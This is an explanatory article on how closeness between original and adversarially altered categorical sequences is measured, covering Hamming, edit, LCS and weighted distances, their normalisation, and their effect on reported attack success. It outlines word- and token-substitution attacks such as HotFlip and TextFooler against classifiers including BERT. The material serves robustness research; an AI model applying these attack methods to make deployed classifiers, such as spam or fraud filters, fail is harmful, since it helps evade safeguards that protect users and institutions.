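# Measuring how close adversarial sequences stay to their originals: distances for categorical data and their trade-off with attack success

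## Why closeness has to be measured, and why it is hard for discrete data

An adversarial sequence is a list of discrete items, such as the words of a message or the purchases on a bank card, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model changes its answer while the correct answer stays the same. Researchers build such sequences to find out how easily someone could make a model fail on purpose, as when a spammer rewords an email or a loan applicant makes a few purchases to raise a credit score. The altered version counts as a failure of the model only if it is still close to the original, so every such test needs a measure of closeness. Researchers have standard distances for images but no agreed distance for discrete items, and their choice can determine whether a model looks robust.

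Categorical sequences are ordered lists whose items, called tokens, come from a finite set with no built-in numerical scale. The sentence "this was a good movie" is a sequence of five word tokens, or a longer sequence of characters if the model works letter by letter. A history of card transactions is also a categorical sequence. *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) represents each transaction as a single token such as 4814_1030_3, where 4814 is the merchant category code (the kind of business), 1030 is the type of transaction, and 3 is the amount, on a scale of ten bins from the smallest purchases (0) to the largest (9). Three days of a client's spending came to about ten tokens on average.

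A classifier assigns each sequence one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. Changing one letter can be enough to change the label. In an example from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a news classifier labeled a story about the centenary of Soweto "World" with 57% confidence, then "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence after "mood" was changed to "mooP". Classifiers of card transaction histories are about as easy to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), attacks that changed or added no more than two transactions on average altered the model's prediction at least 80% of the time, in datasets whose mean history length ranged from 42 to 268 transactions.

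### The formal problem

Write x for the original sequence, x′ for the altered one, f for the classifier, d for a distance and ε for the largest distance allowed. Starting from an x that f classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition in this form for images and states the assumption behind it, that every x′ within ε of x has the same correct label as x. The correct label of x is written O(x), where O stands for "oracle", in practice a careful human. The attacker starts from a correct prediction, so f(x) = O(x), and the assumption gives O(x′) = O(x). Since the attack changes the prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x), it follows that f(x′) ≠ O(x′), which means the model is wrong on x′. Without the assumption,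 the attacker has shown only that the model gives different answers to different inputs.

Papers on text often replace the maximum distance with a minimum similarity score, as Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) do in *Is BERT Really Robust?* Both limits are meant to keep the adversarial text close to the original.

Without a limit on distance, the problem is trivial because the attacker could submit an unrelated input from another class, and almost any model would "fail" on every test item. The distance stands in for the oracle, a person who could judge each candidate x′ directly. Asking the oracle would be right in principle, but attacks try too many candidates for this to be practical. Jin and colleagues, for example, sent an average of 1,134 queries per film review to BERT, a widely used language model from Google.

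### When the stand-in fails

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from machine translation in which replacing one word turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly". The translation changes completely, as it should. An evaluation based only on the output, or only on the number of changed words, would count this as a successful attack even though the model responded correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment classification, where changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the classifier's label.

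Such cases also occur in real data. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports a word-replacement attack with a success rate above 99%. On the fact-checking data, against the toughest of the three target models, the automatic scores were high: 0.84 out of 1 for meaning and 0.97 for character overlap. But human raters also judged a sample of the altered texts, nearly all from that same combination of data and model. They found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample covers only one of the five tasks, so these figures may not apply to the others, but most of the reported successes on this task probably did not preserve the original meaning.

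A few researchers check directly whether altered text keeps its original label. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) had an annotator re-judge 690 claims that a language model had rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques, and kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the correct verdict in more than 80% of cases. Those fifteen averaged 90.22%, so about one in ten of their rewritten claims still lost its original label, mostly because the annotator could no longer tell whether the claim was true.

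The opposite error also occurs, when a change within the allowed distance alters the correct label but not the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. They also tested a digit classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a set distance. When they altered images within that distance, the classifier agreed with human labels on only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but the distance allowed changes that made people read a different digit.

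Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that never makes either error is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They call such a distance aligned with the oracle, meaning that for every input, all inputs with the same correct label are nearer than any input with a different one. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example. An attack needs less than full alignment, since the correct label has to stay the same only within a small neighbourhood of x. For images, one can usually make that neighbourhood small enough, but for discrete data this is often impossible.

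### Pixels and tokens

A digital image typically stores each pixel value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels of brightness. A change of one level is invisible, and an attacker can make it everywhere at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why such small changes can alter a model's output. Suppose part of the model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. The attacker raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. Every change then increases the sum, by εmn in total, so the effect grows in proportion to n even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. Their best-known example uses ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. For an image of 150,000 pixel values, that increases the sum by 1,050m.

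Recent work supports this argument. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that as the number of input values grows, attackers need less distortion to reach the same success rate, even when they must force one particular wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the observation that the original and altered pictures can look identical to the human eye, in which case the correct label has clearly not changed.

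None of this applies to tokens. An attacker cannot change a word by 0.7%, only keep it or replace it. In SNLI, a standard collection of short sentences for testing language understanding, the average text that Jin and colleagues attacked has eight words, so the smallest possible substitution alters an eighth of it. Two different texts are also never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Reducing ε, the usual remedy for images, does not help either. In "this was a good movie", replacing one word can change the correct label, and no smaller change is possible. If d counts changed words, the only ε that guarantees an unchanged label is therefore zero.

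Changes that readers can see don't necessarily mislead them, though. When Ebrahimi and colleagues altered a few characters in news items, readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Readers easily correct a typo, but a swapped word gives them no visible error to correct.

The numbers attached to tokens don't measure closeness either. Software stores each word as its position in a vocabulary list, and word 4,112 is no more like word 4,113 than like word 9. Merchant codes are also just labels. The amount bin in 4814_1030_3 is ordered, so bin 3 is closer to bin 4 than to bin 9, but because the bin is combined with the two codes in a single token, a count of changed tokens treats a move to either bin the same. Neural networks convert every token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and the distance between embeddings can be measured. But most points between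 two embeddings don't correspond to any token, so an attacker who makes a small move in that space must then jump to a real token. Words with nearby embeddings may still differ in meaning, so Jin and colleagues had to use word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms.

### Four senses of "close"

Work on adversarial sequences uses "close" in at least four senses: the attacker made few edits, the altered sequence keeps its meaning, it would pass for real data, or the attacker had the means and permission to make the changes. The Shakespeare line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", used by Morris and colleagues, shows how easily an altered sequence can be close in one of the first three senses but not another.

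| Altered version | Words edited | Same meaning? | Passes for Shakespeare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | 1 | no | yes |
| Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | 1 | yes | no |
| Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | 2 | yes | no |
| Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | 3 | yes | no |

By edit count "winter's" ties for closest, and it is the only version that changes what the line means.

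What counts as "the same meaning" depends on the data. For malware, it means that the altered program still does its damage. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) proposes checking this with a suite of automated tests, separately from whether the program looks genuine to a human analyst. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues observe that the idea is much less developed for card histories. In one of their tasks, the model predicts a client's age group. Purchases don't change a client's age, so the correct label stays the same after any number of edits. A limit on edits still matters, because a wholly invented history gives the model no real information about the client, and its error would prove little.

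Permission and cost matter most outside text. A bank client can add transactions, usually only at the end of the history, but cannot delete those already on file. Removing one old purchase would therefore be impossible for the client, even though it is only a single edit. In other settings, the attacker is free to make large changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past a copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture. The content has to survive, but nobody benefits from keeping the video close to the original.

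How researchers enforce these conditions can affect the result more than anything else. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that assess single loan records, not sequences, under a fixed limit on the size of the change. When the attack ran freely and invalid records were thrown out afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid records with a changed prediction remained. When the search itself enforced the rules of the data and the attacker's limits, the average was 2,832.3. The low figure would have made the model look almost immune. On a second dataset, of online payments, enforcing validity produced more usable attacks, but restricting the attacker to fields it could really alter then suppressed them. This shows that a record can be valid even if the attacker could not produce it.

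### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

How few edits an attacker needs depends partly on what they can see of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internals, from score-based attacks, which use only the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, is a white-box attack. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how each possible token swap would change the error, then picks the most damaging one. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, needs only scores. It ranks words by how much the prediction shifts when each is deleted, then replaces the most important ones with synonyms until the label changes. *LBA* (2026) presents a label-only attack on text that works with few queries, and uses the language model GPT-4o to check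 whether the attack's successes come from altering the meaning.

Two figures summarise how an attack went. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial sequence that meets its closeness constraint, the condition that says how near is near enough. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Papers do not all define the success rate alike, but on these definitions one figure gives the other:

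after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on single sentences from film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 74.5/86.0, or 87%. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDB, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85%. The success rates are similar, but which altered texts stayed closer to their originals depends on how the changes are measured. The full reviews stayed closer by the share of words changed, which was 6.1%, compared with 16.7% for the single sentences. The single sentences stayed closer by the number of words changed, because they average 20 words and the reviews 215, so the attack replaced about three words per sentence and thirteen per review.

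## Counting edits: Hamming distance, edit distance and word error rate

An attack that only replaces tokens, as TextFooler does, leaves the length of the sequence unchanged, so one can measure the change by comparing the two versions position by position. The number of mismatches is the Hamming distance. For two sequences x and y of the same length n,

d_H(x, y) = the number of positions i, from 1 to n, where x_i ≠ y_i.

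Hamming distance is misleading when tokens shift. Suppose a bank's model reads a client's last five purchases, which are (grocery, fuel, pharmacy, cash, cinema). The client goes to the cinema again, the oldest purchase drops out, and the model now reads (fuel, pharmacy, cash, cinema, cinema). The two sequences match only in the last position, so their Hamming distance is 4 out of 5, even though four of the five original purchases remain in the same order.

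Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, allows for the shift. Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, define it as the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The distance between the two purchase sequences is 2, for deleting "grocery" from the front and inserting "cinema" at the end. One edit is not enough, because both sequences have five tokens, so a single edit would have to be a substitution, and they differ in four places. Even 2 is arguably too high, since the client made only one new purchase.

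Two variants change what counts as a single edit. The longest-common-subsequence distance allows insertions and deletions but no substitutions. A common subsequence is a list of tokens that appear in both sequences in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If LCS(x, y) is the length of the longest one, then

d_LCS(x, y) = |x| + |y| − 2·LCS(x, y),

where |x| is the length of x. The purchases share (fuel, pharmacy, cash, cinema), so the distance is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, obtains the same quantity from edit distance by charging 2 for a substitution, which makes sense because replacing a token then takes one deletion and one insertion. The other variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, keeps all three operations and adds a swap of two neighbouring tokens as a single edit. It suits typing errors such as "form" for "from".

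| Change to a sequence of n tokens | Hamming | Edit | LCS | Edit with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one token | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Insert one token | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap two different neighbours | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Delete the first token and append a new one | up to n | up to 2 | up to 2 | up to 2 |

### When an edit count is a true distance

A distance is a metric if it is zero only when the two sequences are identical, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Hamming distance is a metric on sequences of equal length, and edit distance is a metric on sequences of any length. Edit distance is the same in both directions because each insertion, deletion or substitution can be undone by a single edit, so the shortest list of edits from x to y can be reversed. It satisfies the triangle inequality because the shortest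 list of edits from x to y, followed by the shortest list from y to z, turns x into z, so the distance from x to z can't be larger than their combined length. The same argument applies to LCS distance.

An attack usually builds its altered sequence one edit at a time. The triangle inequality guarantees that after k edits, the sequence is at most k away from the original.

Edit distance is not symmetric when the attacker can add tokens but not remove them, or the reverse. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, define an edit distance for any chosen subset of the three operations and write it with an arrow from x to the altered sequence, because the direction can matter. For example, if a bank client can only add purchases, one new purchase takes the history from five tokens to six, at distance 1, but no number of additions leads back to five, so the distance in that direction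 is infinite. This asymmetry matters little in practice, because a closeness constraint uses only the distance from the original to the altered version, and their robustness proofs don't depend on symmetry.

### The recurrence and a worked table

Trying every possible list of edits would take far too long, but a simple method called dynamic programming finds the minimum. According to Gorbachev (2026), in *Edit Distance Approximation*, researchers discovered it independently in several contexts; the papers Gorbachev cites date from 1968 to 1974. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i tokens of x and the first j tokens of y. Against an empty sequence, the only option is to delete or insert everything:

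D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

For the other cells, compare the last token of each part. If x_i = y_j, the match is free:

D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1).

If x_i ≠ y_j, take the cheapest of three options and add 1:

D(i, j) = 1 + min{ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) }.

The three terms stand for replacing x_i with y_j, deleting x_i, and inserting y_j. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines the rule starting from the first tokens instead of the last, which gives the same distance.

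Here is the full table for the purchases, with the original down the side and the later sequence across the top.

| | (empty) | fuel | pharmacy | cash | cinema | cinema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| grocery | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| fuel | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| pharmacy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| cash | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cinema | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

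The cell for "grocery" against "fuel" is a mismatch, so its value is 1 plus the smallest of its three neighbours, which are 0 (diagonally above), 1 (above) and 1 (to the left). This gives 1. The cell below it compares "fuel" with "fuel", a match, so it takes the 1 from its upper-left neighbour. The bottom right cell holds the edit distance, 2. Tracing the choices backwards from there recovers the edits. The diagonal of 1s from "fuel" to the first "cinema" is the block of four purchases the sequences share. The step down from the top left corner deletes "grocery", and the step right in the last row inserts the extra "cinema".

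Keeping only the rule's diagonal option gives Hamming distance, and removing that option for mismatches gives LCS distance. Some fields also weight substitutions differently, by replacing the 1 with a number that depends on the substitution.

The usual shortcut for counting swaps adds one more option, D(i−2, j−2) + 1, wherever the last two tokens of one part are the last two of the other in reverse order. It cannot edit two tokens again after swapping them, so it can violate the triangle inequality. For example, changing (fuel, cash) to (cash, fuel) takes one swap, and changing that to (cash, cinema, fuel) takes one insertion, for a total of 2. But the shortcut gives a distance of 3 between (fuel, cash) and (cash, cinema, fuel). The full Damerau–Levenshtein distance gives 2 and is a metric, so a paper that counts swaps should specify which version it used.

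### How long the calculation takes

The table has (|x| + 1)(|y| + 1) cells, and each takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time grows with the product of the two lengths. For sequences of equal length n, that is O(n²), meaning at most a constant times n². Two histories of ten transactions, about the average length in the card data that Fursov and colleagues attacked, need a table of 121 cells. Two film reviews of 215 words need 46,656 cells, which still take far less computation than running a language model. The method is impractical for very long sequences. Backurs and Indyk cite an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes this way would take about 95 years.

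Decades of work have improved the exact method only slightly. The fastest algorithm that Backurs and Indyk list takes O(n²/log² n) time, and their theorem suggests that no one will do much better. They show that if an algorithm could compute edit distance in O(n^(2−δ)) time for some fixed δ > 0, such as O(n^1.99), then it could be used to solve a logic problem faster than anyone knows how to. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to N variables satisfies M clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. Trying every assignment takes about 2^N steps, and a fast edit-distance algorithm would reduce this to M^O(1)·2^((1−ε)N) for some fixed ε > 0.

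The proof uses Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of deciding whether two lists of 0/1 vectors contain a pair, one from each list, with no position where both have a 1. Backurs and Indyk encode every coordinate as a short string. In the first list, 0 becomes 0111 and 1 becomes 0001; in the second, 0 becomes 0011 and 1 becomes 1111. Long runs of a padding symbol on both sides keep these strings aligned. The edit distance between two of them is 3 if both coordinates are 1, and 1 otherwise, so each shared 1 adds 2 to the total. Further padding creates a second way to align two whole vectors, at a fixed cost, which caps the distance. Every pair that shares a 1 is then at the same distance C₁, and every orthogonal pair is at a smaller distance C₀. Joining the encoded vectors of each list end to end gives two long strings, and the distance between them shows whether an orthogonal pair exists.

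The assumption in the title of their paper, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), has since turned out to be false. SETH says that no fixed ε > 0 allows satisfiability problems with N variables to be solved in 2^((1−ε)N) time for every bound on clause length. In October 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, published algorithms that refute it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow adds that the consequences people drew from SETH may still be true.

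The edit-distance barrier has survived so far because its proof needs a weaker assumption than SETH. The new algorithms work only when there is a fixed limit on the number of conditions per clause. The theorem of Backurs and Indyk uses the corresponding hypothesis for clauses of any length, which remains open, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs roughly quadratic time is also open. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that a fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would have refuted SETH, but that the known reductions do not turn a refutation of SETH into such an algorithm. Zhou proposes a replacement hypothesis under which the quadratic barrier holds for both edit distance and LCS, even for strings of only two symbols. Still, the case for the barrier is now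 weaker, because SETH was one of the main reasons for believing it.

Researchers who test attacks can usually avoid the barrier. Gorbachev describes a classic algorithm by Landau and Vishkin that takes O(N + k²) time, where N is the total length of the two sequences and k is their distance. Checking whether two traces of 10,000 system calls are within ten edits of each other takes about 100 million cells with the full table, whereas N + k² is 20,100. The barrier also doesn't apply to approximate answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a randomised algorithm that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the true edit distance in close to linear time when all edits have equal weight.

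### Dividing by length

Word error rate (WER) is edit distance with whole tokens as the unit. The name comes from speech recognition, where it means the number of edits divided by the length of the original. Attack papers are less consistent. Fursov and colleagues use "WER" for the bare count, and for a normalised version they divide by the length of the longer sequence:

WER_norm(x, y) = WER(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|).

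The three conventions can disagree by a lot, as a few simple cases show.

| Change | Bare count | Divided by original length | Divided by longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 1 token of 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Replace 1 token of 500 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Replace all 5 tokens of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Append 5 tokens to 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Append 15 tokens to 5 | 15 | 3 | 0.75 |

One edit gives the same count in a 5-token sequence as in a 500-token one, but either ratio is a hundred times larger for the shorter sequence. The choice of measure matters even more when it sets a limit. A limit of one edit lets an attacker change a fifth of the shorter sequence. A limit of 10% allows 50 edits in the longer sequence but none in the shorter one, where a single edit is already 20%.

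The two ratios differ for insertions. Dividing by the original length gives appending five tokens to a five-token sequence the same score as replacing all five, although only appending preserves the original. This ratio can also exceed 1, so it isn't really a percentage. Dividing by the longer length keeps the result between 0 and 1 but gives insertions less weight, because each one increases the denominator as well as the count. As more text is appended, the ratio approaches 1 but never reaches it.

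This affects published comparisons. Fursov and colleagues ran one of their attacks on news items under several restrictions. The average normalised WER was 0.51 when the attack could only add tokens and 0.50 when it could only replace them. Although these scores are nearly equal, a ten-word item at about 0.5 would have gained around ten words in the first case and had five replaced in the second. Dividing by the original length would have given roughly 1.0 and 0.5.

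Neither ratio is a metric. Dividing by the original length breaks symmetry, because adding one token to a sequence of five gives 1/5 and removing it again gives 1/6. Dividing by the longer length is symmetric but breaks the triangle inequality. Changing (fuel, cash) to (fuel, cash, fuel) takes one edit, or 1/3, and changing that to (cash, fuel) takes another 1/3. Changing (fuel, cash) directly to (cash, fuel) takes two edits on a length of two, which is 1, more than the 2/3 total of the two steps. An attack that checks only the size of each step could therefore end up further from the original than the sum of its steps, so it should always compare its final sequence with the original.

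The average edit ratio over a test set also depends on how it is computed. Suppose the set has one sequence of 5 tokens and one of 500, with one edit in each. The mean of the two ratios is 0.101, while dividing all the edits by all the tokens gives 2/505, or about 0.004. Both are reasonable summaries, but they differ by a factor of about 25, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

The choice between a count and a ratio depends on what the limit is supposed to represent. If every edit costs the attacker money, as a purchase does, the count is the natural measure. If the limit is meant to keep readers from noticing the edits, a ratio is probably better, though neither measure shows when changing a single word reverses the meaning of a sentence.

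### Characters, subwords or words

The number of edits depends on what counts as a token. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" is one edit out of five words, or 0.2. In characters, it is three edits (two substitutions and a deletion) out of 21, counting spaces, or 0.14. A single wrong letter is the smallest possible change in characters but counts as a full replacement in words.

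The unit can also change which altered text is closest to the original. In the Shakespeare line from Morris and colleagues, the versions with "winter's" and "compares" tie when edits are counted in words. In characters, "compares" is one edit away, "winter's" is four and the garbled version is nine. Counting characters therefore puts "winter's", which changes the meaning, further away than the harmless grammatical slip, as one would want. It doesn't do so reliably, since "now" and "not" are only one character apart.

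Many language models read text as subwords, which may be whole common words or fragments of rare ones. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces. Huang and colleagues apply their edit distance to the tokenizer's output, so a single typo may count as more than one edit. If the tokenizer stores "mood" as one piece but splits the misspelling "mooP" into "moo" and "P", the change takes one substitution and one insertion. Another tokenizer might give a different count for the same two texts, so subword distances are not directly comparable between models that use different tokenizers.

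Outside text, there is often less choice of unit for counting edits. Fursov and colleagues remark that their non-text data has no level other than the token. That is true once the tokens are defined, but the edit count depends on how they are defined. If the merchant code, transaction type and amount bin of a card purchase were separate tokens, changing only the amount would edit one token out of three instead of replacing the whole purchase.

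### How many sequences lie within two edits

Distance also doesn't show how many different sequences an attacker can choose from. Let n be the length of the original and V the number of token types. Replacing tokens at exactly k positions gives

C(n, k)·(V − 1)^k

different sequences, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k positions from n, and each position then has V − 1 new tokens to choose from. With ten tokens and 200 types, one substitution gives 10 × 199 = 1,990 sequences. Two substitutions at different positions give 45 × 199² = 1,782,045.

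An attacker who can only append two tokens has 200 choices for each, so they can produce 40,000 sequences. If they can insert the two tokens anywhere, they can produce 1 + 12 × 199 + 66 × 199² = 2,616,055. This formula counts each sequence once, even if different insertions produce it. For example, inserting a second "cinema" directly before or directly after an existing one gives the same sequence.

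| Permitted change, for 10 tokens and 200 types | Edit distance | Different sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Delete two tokens | 2 | at most 45 |
| Append two tokens | 2 | 40,000 |
| Replace two tokens | 2 | 1,782,045 |
| Insert two tokens anywhere | 2 | 2,616,055 |

All four rows have the same edit distance, but the number of sequences available to the attacker ranges from a few dozen to more than two million. A model that resists every pair of appended purchases has passed a much easier test than one that resists every pair of replacements, and reporting "at most two edits" for both would hide the difference. A larger set gives the attacker more chances, even though most of the sequences in it would be useless because they look odd or don't change the prediction.

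Length has a similar effect. A single substitution can produce 995 sequences if the original has 5 tokens and 99,500 if it has 500. The edit count is the same in both cases, and either ratio is a hundred times smaller for the longer sequence, even though the attacker has a hundred times as many options. This is one reason to be careful with percentage limits on long inputs, where the attacker can make more edits and has more places to make each one.

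The number of edits allowed also determines what researchers can check exhaustively. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe an earlier method for proving that a text classifier is robust by running part of the model on every text one character replacement away from the original. For long texts with large alphabets, this can take tens of thousands of runs, and allowing two replacements roughly squares that number.

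Huang and colleagues measure the region in which they can guarantee a model's prediction by counting the sequences in it, and report that their method increases the median count by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This count grows very quickly with each additional edit. With a 200-token text and 30,000 token types, going from no substitutions to exactly five multiplies the number of sequences by about 10^32, so an improvement of 30 orders of magnitude can correspond to only about five more edits.

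### Matching the count to the data

Hamming distance suits sequences in which each position has a fixed role and nothing can shift, such as questionnaire answers or protein variants that differ only by substitutions. It also works for attacks that replace words one for one, where it is quicker to compute and easier to explain than edit distance. Edit distance is better when items can appear or disappear, as in typed text, transaction histories and system logs. If replacing an item takes two actions, such as cancelling one order and placing another, LCS distance matches the attacker's effort more closely. A version of edit distance that allows swaps is useful when neighbouring items often change places by accident. For a bank client who can only add purchases, the number of additions is enough, as long as the paper also specifies where in the history they can go.

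Researchers sometimes choose a distance because their method can't handle others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that interval bound propagation, a common technique for proving robustness, assumes inputs of fixed length. It pushes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, and an insertion or deletion changes the number of values. Methods built on it have therefore covered replacements of characters or words but not general edits. A spammer can add a letter as easily as replace one, but a proof that no single replacement can change a spam filter's answer doesn't show that an added letter can't.

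## Distances for transactions, program traces and proteins

Plain edit distance counts every substitution equally, which is misleading when some matter more than others. Changing a purchase in a client's history from a bakery to a grocery shop is one edit, and so is changing it from a bakery to a casino, but a bank would worry much more about the casino. Biologists have the same problem with proteins, because swapping one amino acid for another may barely change a protein's shape or alter it badly. The usual remedy is to give each kind of edit its own weight.

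### Weighted edit distance

Let s(a, b) be the cost of replacing token a with token b, del(a) the cost of deleting a, and ins(b) the cost of inserting b. Keeping a token is free, so s(a, a) = 0. The weighted edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning x into y with at most one edit per token. Dynamic programming still finds it, with the rule

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j−1) + s(x_i, y_j), D(i−1, j) + del(x_i), D(i, j−1) + ins(y_j) }.

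Setting every cost to 1 gives back the ordinary edit distance. An infinite cost forbids an edit altogether.

Edit weights can come from a category tree. Suppose a bank groups its merchant codes into food (grocery, bakery), transport (fuel, taxi) and entertainment (cinema, casino). Replacing a purchase with another from the same group has weight 0.5, and every other edit has weight 1. Changing a history from (grocery, fuel) to (bakery, casino, fuel) takes one replacement within the food group and one insertion, so the distance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

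| | (empty) | bakery | casino | fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| grocery | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| fuel | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The cell for "grocery" against "bakery" is 0.5 because both belong to the food group. Inserting "casino" adds 1 and matching "fuel" adds nothing, so the weighted distance is 1.5, compared with 2 for the plain edit count. With a distance limit of 1, an attacker could make two replacements within groups but only one between groups.

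The replacement weights have to be consistent with one another. If replacing a with b has a weight of 5, but replacing a with c and then c with b has a total weight of 2, the rule still uses 5 because it edits each token only once. Weights from a tree like this one don't have that problem. For other weight tables, one can first lower each weight to the smallest total for any sequence of replacements between the two tokens.

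### Weights from frequencies

A bank without a category tree can take its weights from the data. Chandola, Boriah and Kumar (2007), in *Similarity Measures for Categorical Data*, compared 14 similarity measures for records with several categorical fields. The simplest, called overlap, gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so it contains the same information as Hamming distance. In their example, overlap gives a blue square and a blue circle the same similarity as a green square and a green circle, even though the data contain 25 of each blue shape and only two green squares and one green circle.

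Two of the other measures use frequency in opposite ways. Let N be the number of records and f(a) the number that contain the value a. Chandola and colleagues convert a distance d into a similarity with the formula 1/(1 + d), and undoing that step gives these distances between two different values:

occurrence frequency: d(a, b) = log(N/f(a)) × log(N/f(b))

inverse occurrence frequency: d(a, b) = log f(a) × log f(b)

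If 1,000 of 10,000 purchases are groceries, 1,000 are fuel, 10 are from casinos and 10 are from pawnshops, the distances, using base-10 logarithms, are as follows.

| Replacement | Occurrence frequency | Inverse occurrence frequency |
|---|---|---|
| grocery with fuel | 1 | 9 |
| grocery with casino | 3 | 3 |
| casino with pawnshop | 9 | 1 |

The two measures rank the replacements in opposite orders, so describing a distance as "frequency-weighted" gives very little information about it. Both also violate the triangle inequality. Under occurrence frequency, the distances from casino to grocery and from grocery to pawnshop add up to 3 + 3 = 6, less than the distance of 9 for replacing casino directly with pawnshop.

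Chandola and colleagues tested the measures on outlier detection, using 23 datasets. They ranked test records by distance to the tenth-nearest normal record and scored each measure by the share of true outliers in the top half of the ranking. Half of the test records were outliers, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. Overlap averaged 0.59, occurrence frequency 0.66 and inverse occurrence frequency 0.49. The best average, 0.67, came from a measure they derived from information theory, but no measure was best on every dataset.

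Spotting outliers is similar to a fraud analyst's job, which is some reason to prefer occurrence frequency for keeping an altered history inconspicuous. But this evidence is indirect because the tests did not involve attacks on a model. Occurrence frequency also doesn't account for what the categories mean. In the example above, replacing groceries with fuel gives the same distance as replacing them with any other category that has 1,000 purchases.

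### Amino acids

Proteins have better-founded weights. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, of 20 common types. Biologists have compared related proteins from many organisms and counted how often one type takes the place of another in stretches that evolution has otherwise preserved. The BLOSUM62 matrix turns these counts into a whole-number score B(a, b) for each pair of types, with higher scores for replacements that occur more often. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, define a distance from it for two proteins of equal length:

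d(x, x′) = the sum over all positions i of B(x_i, x_i) − B(x_i, x′_i).

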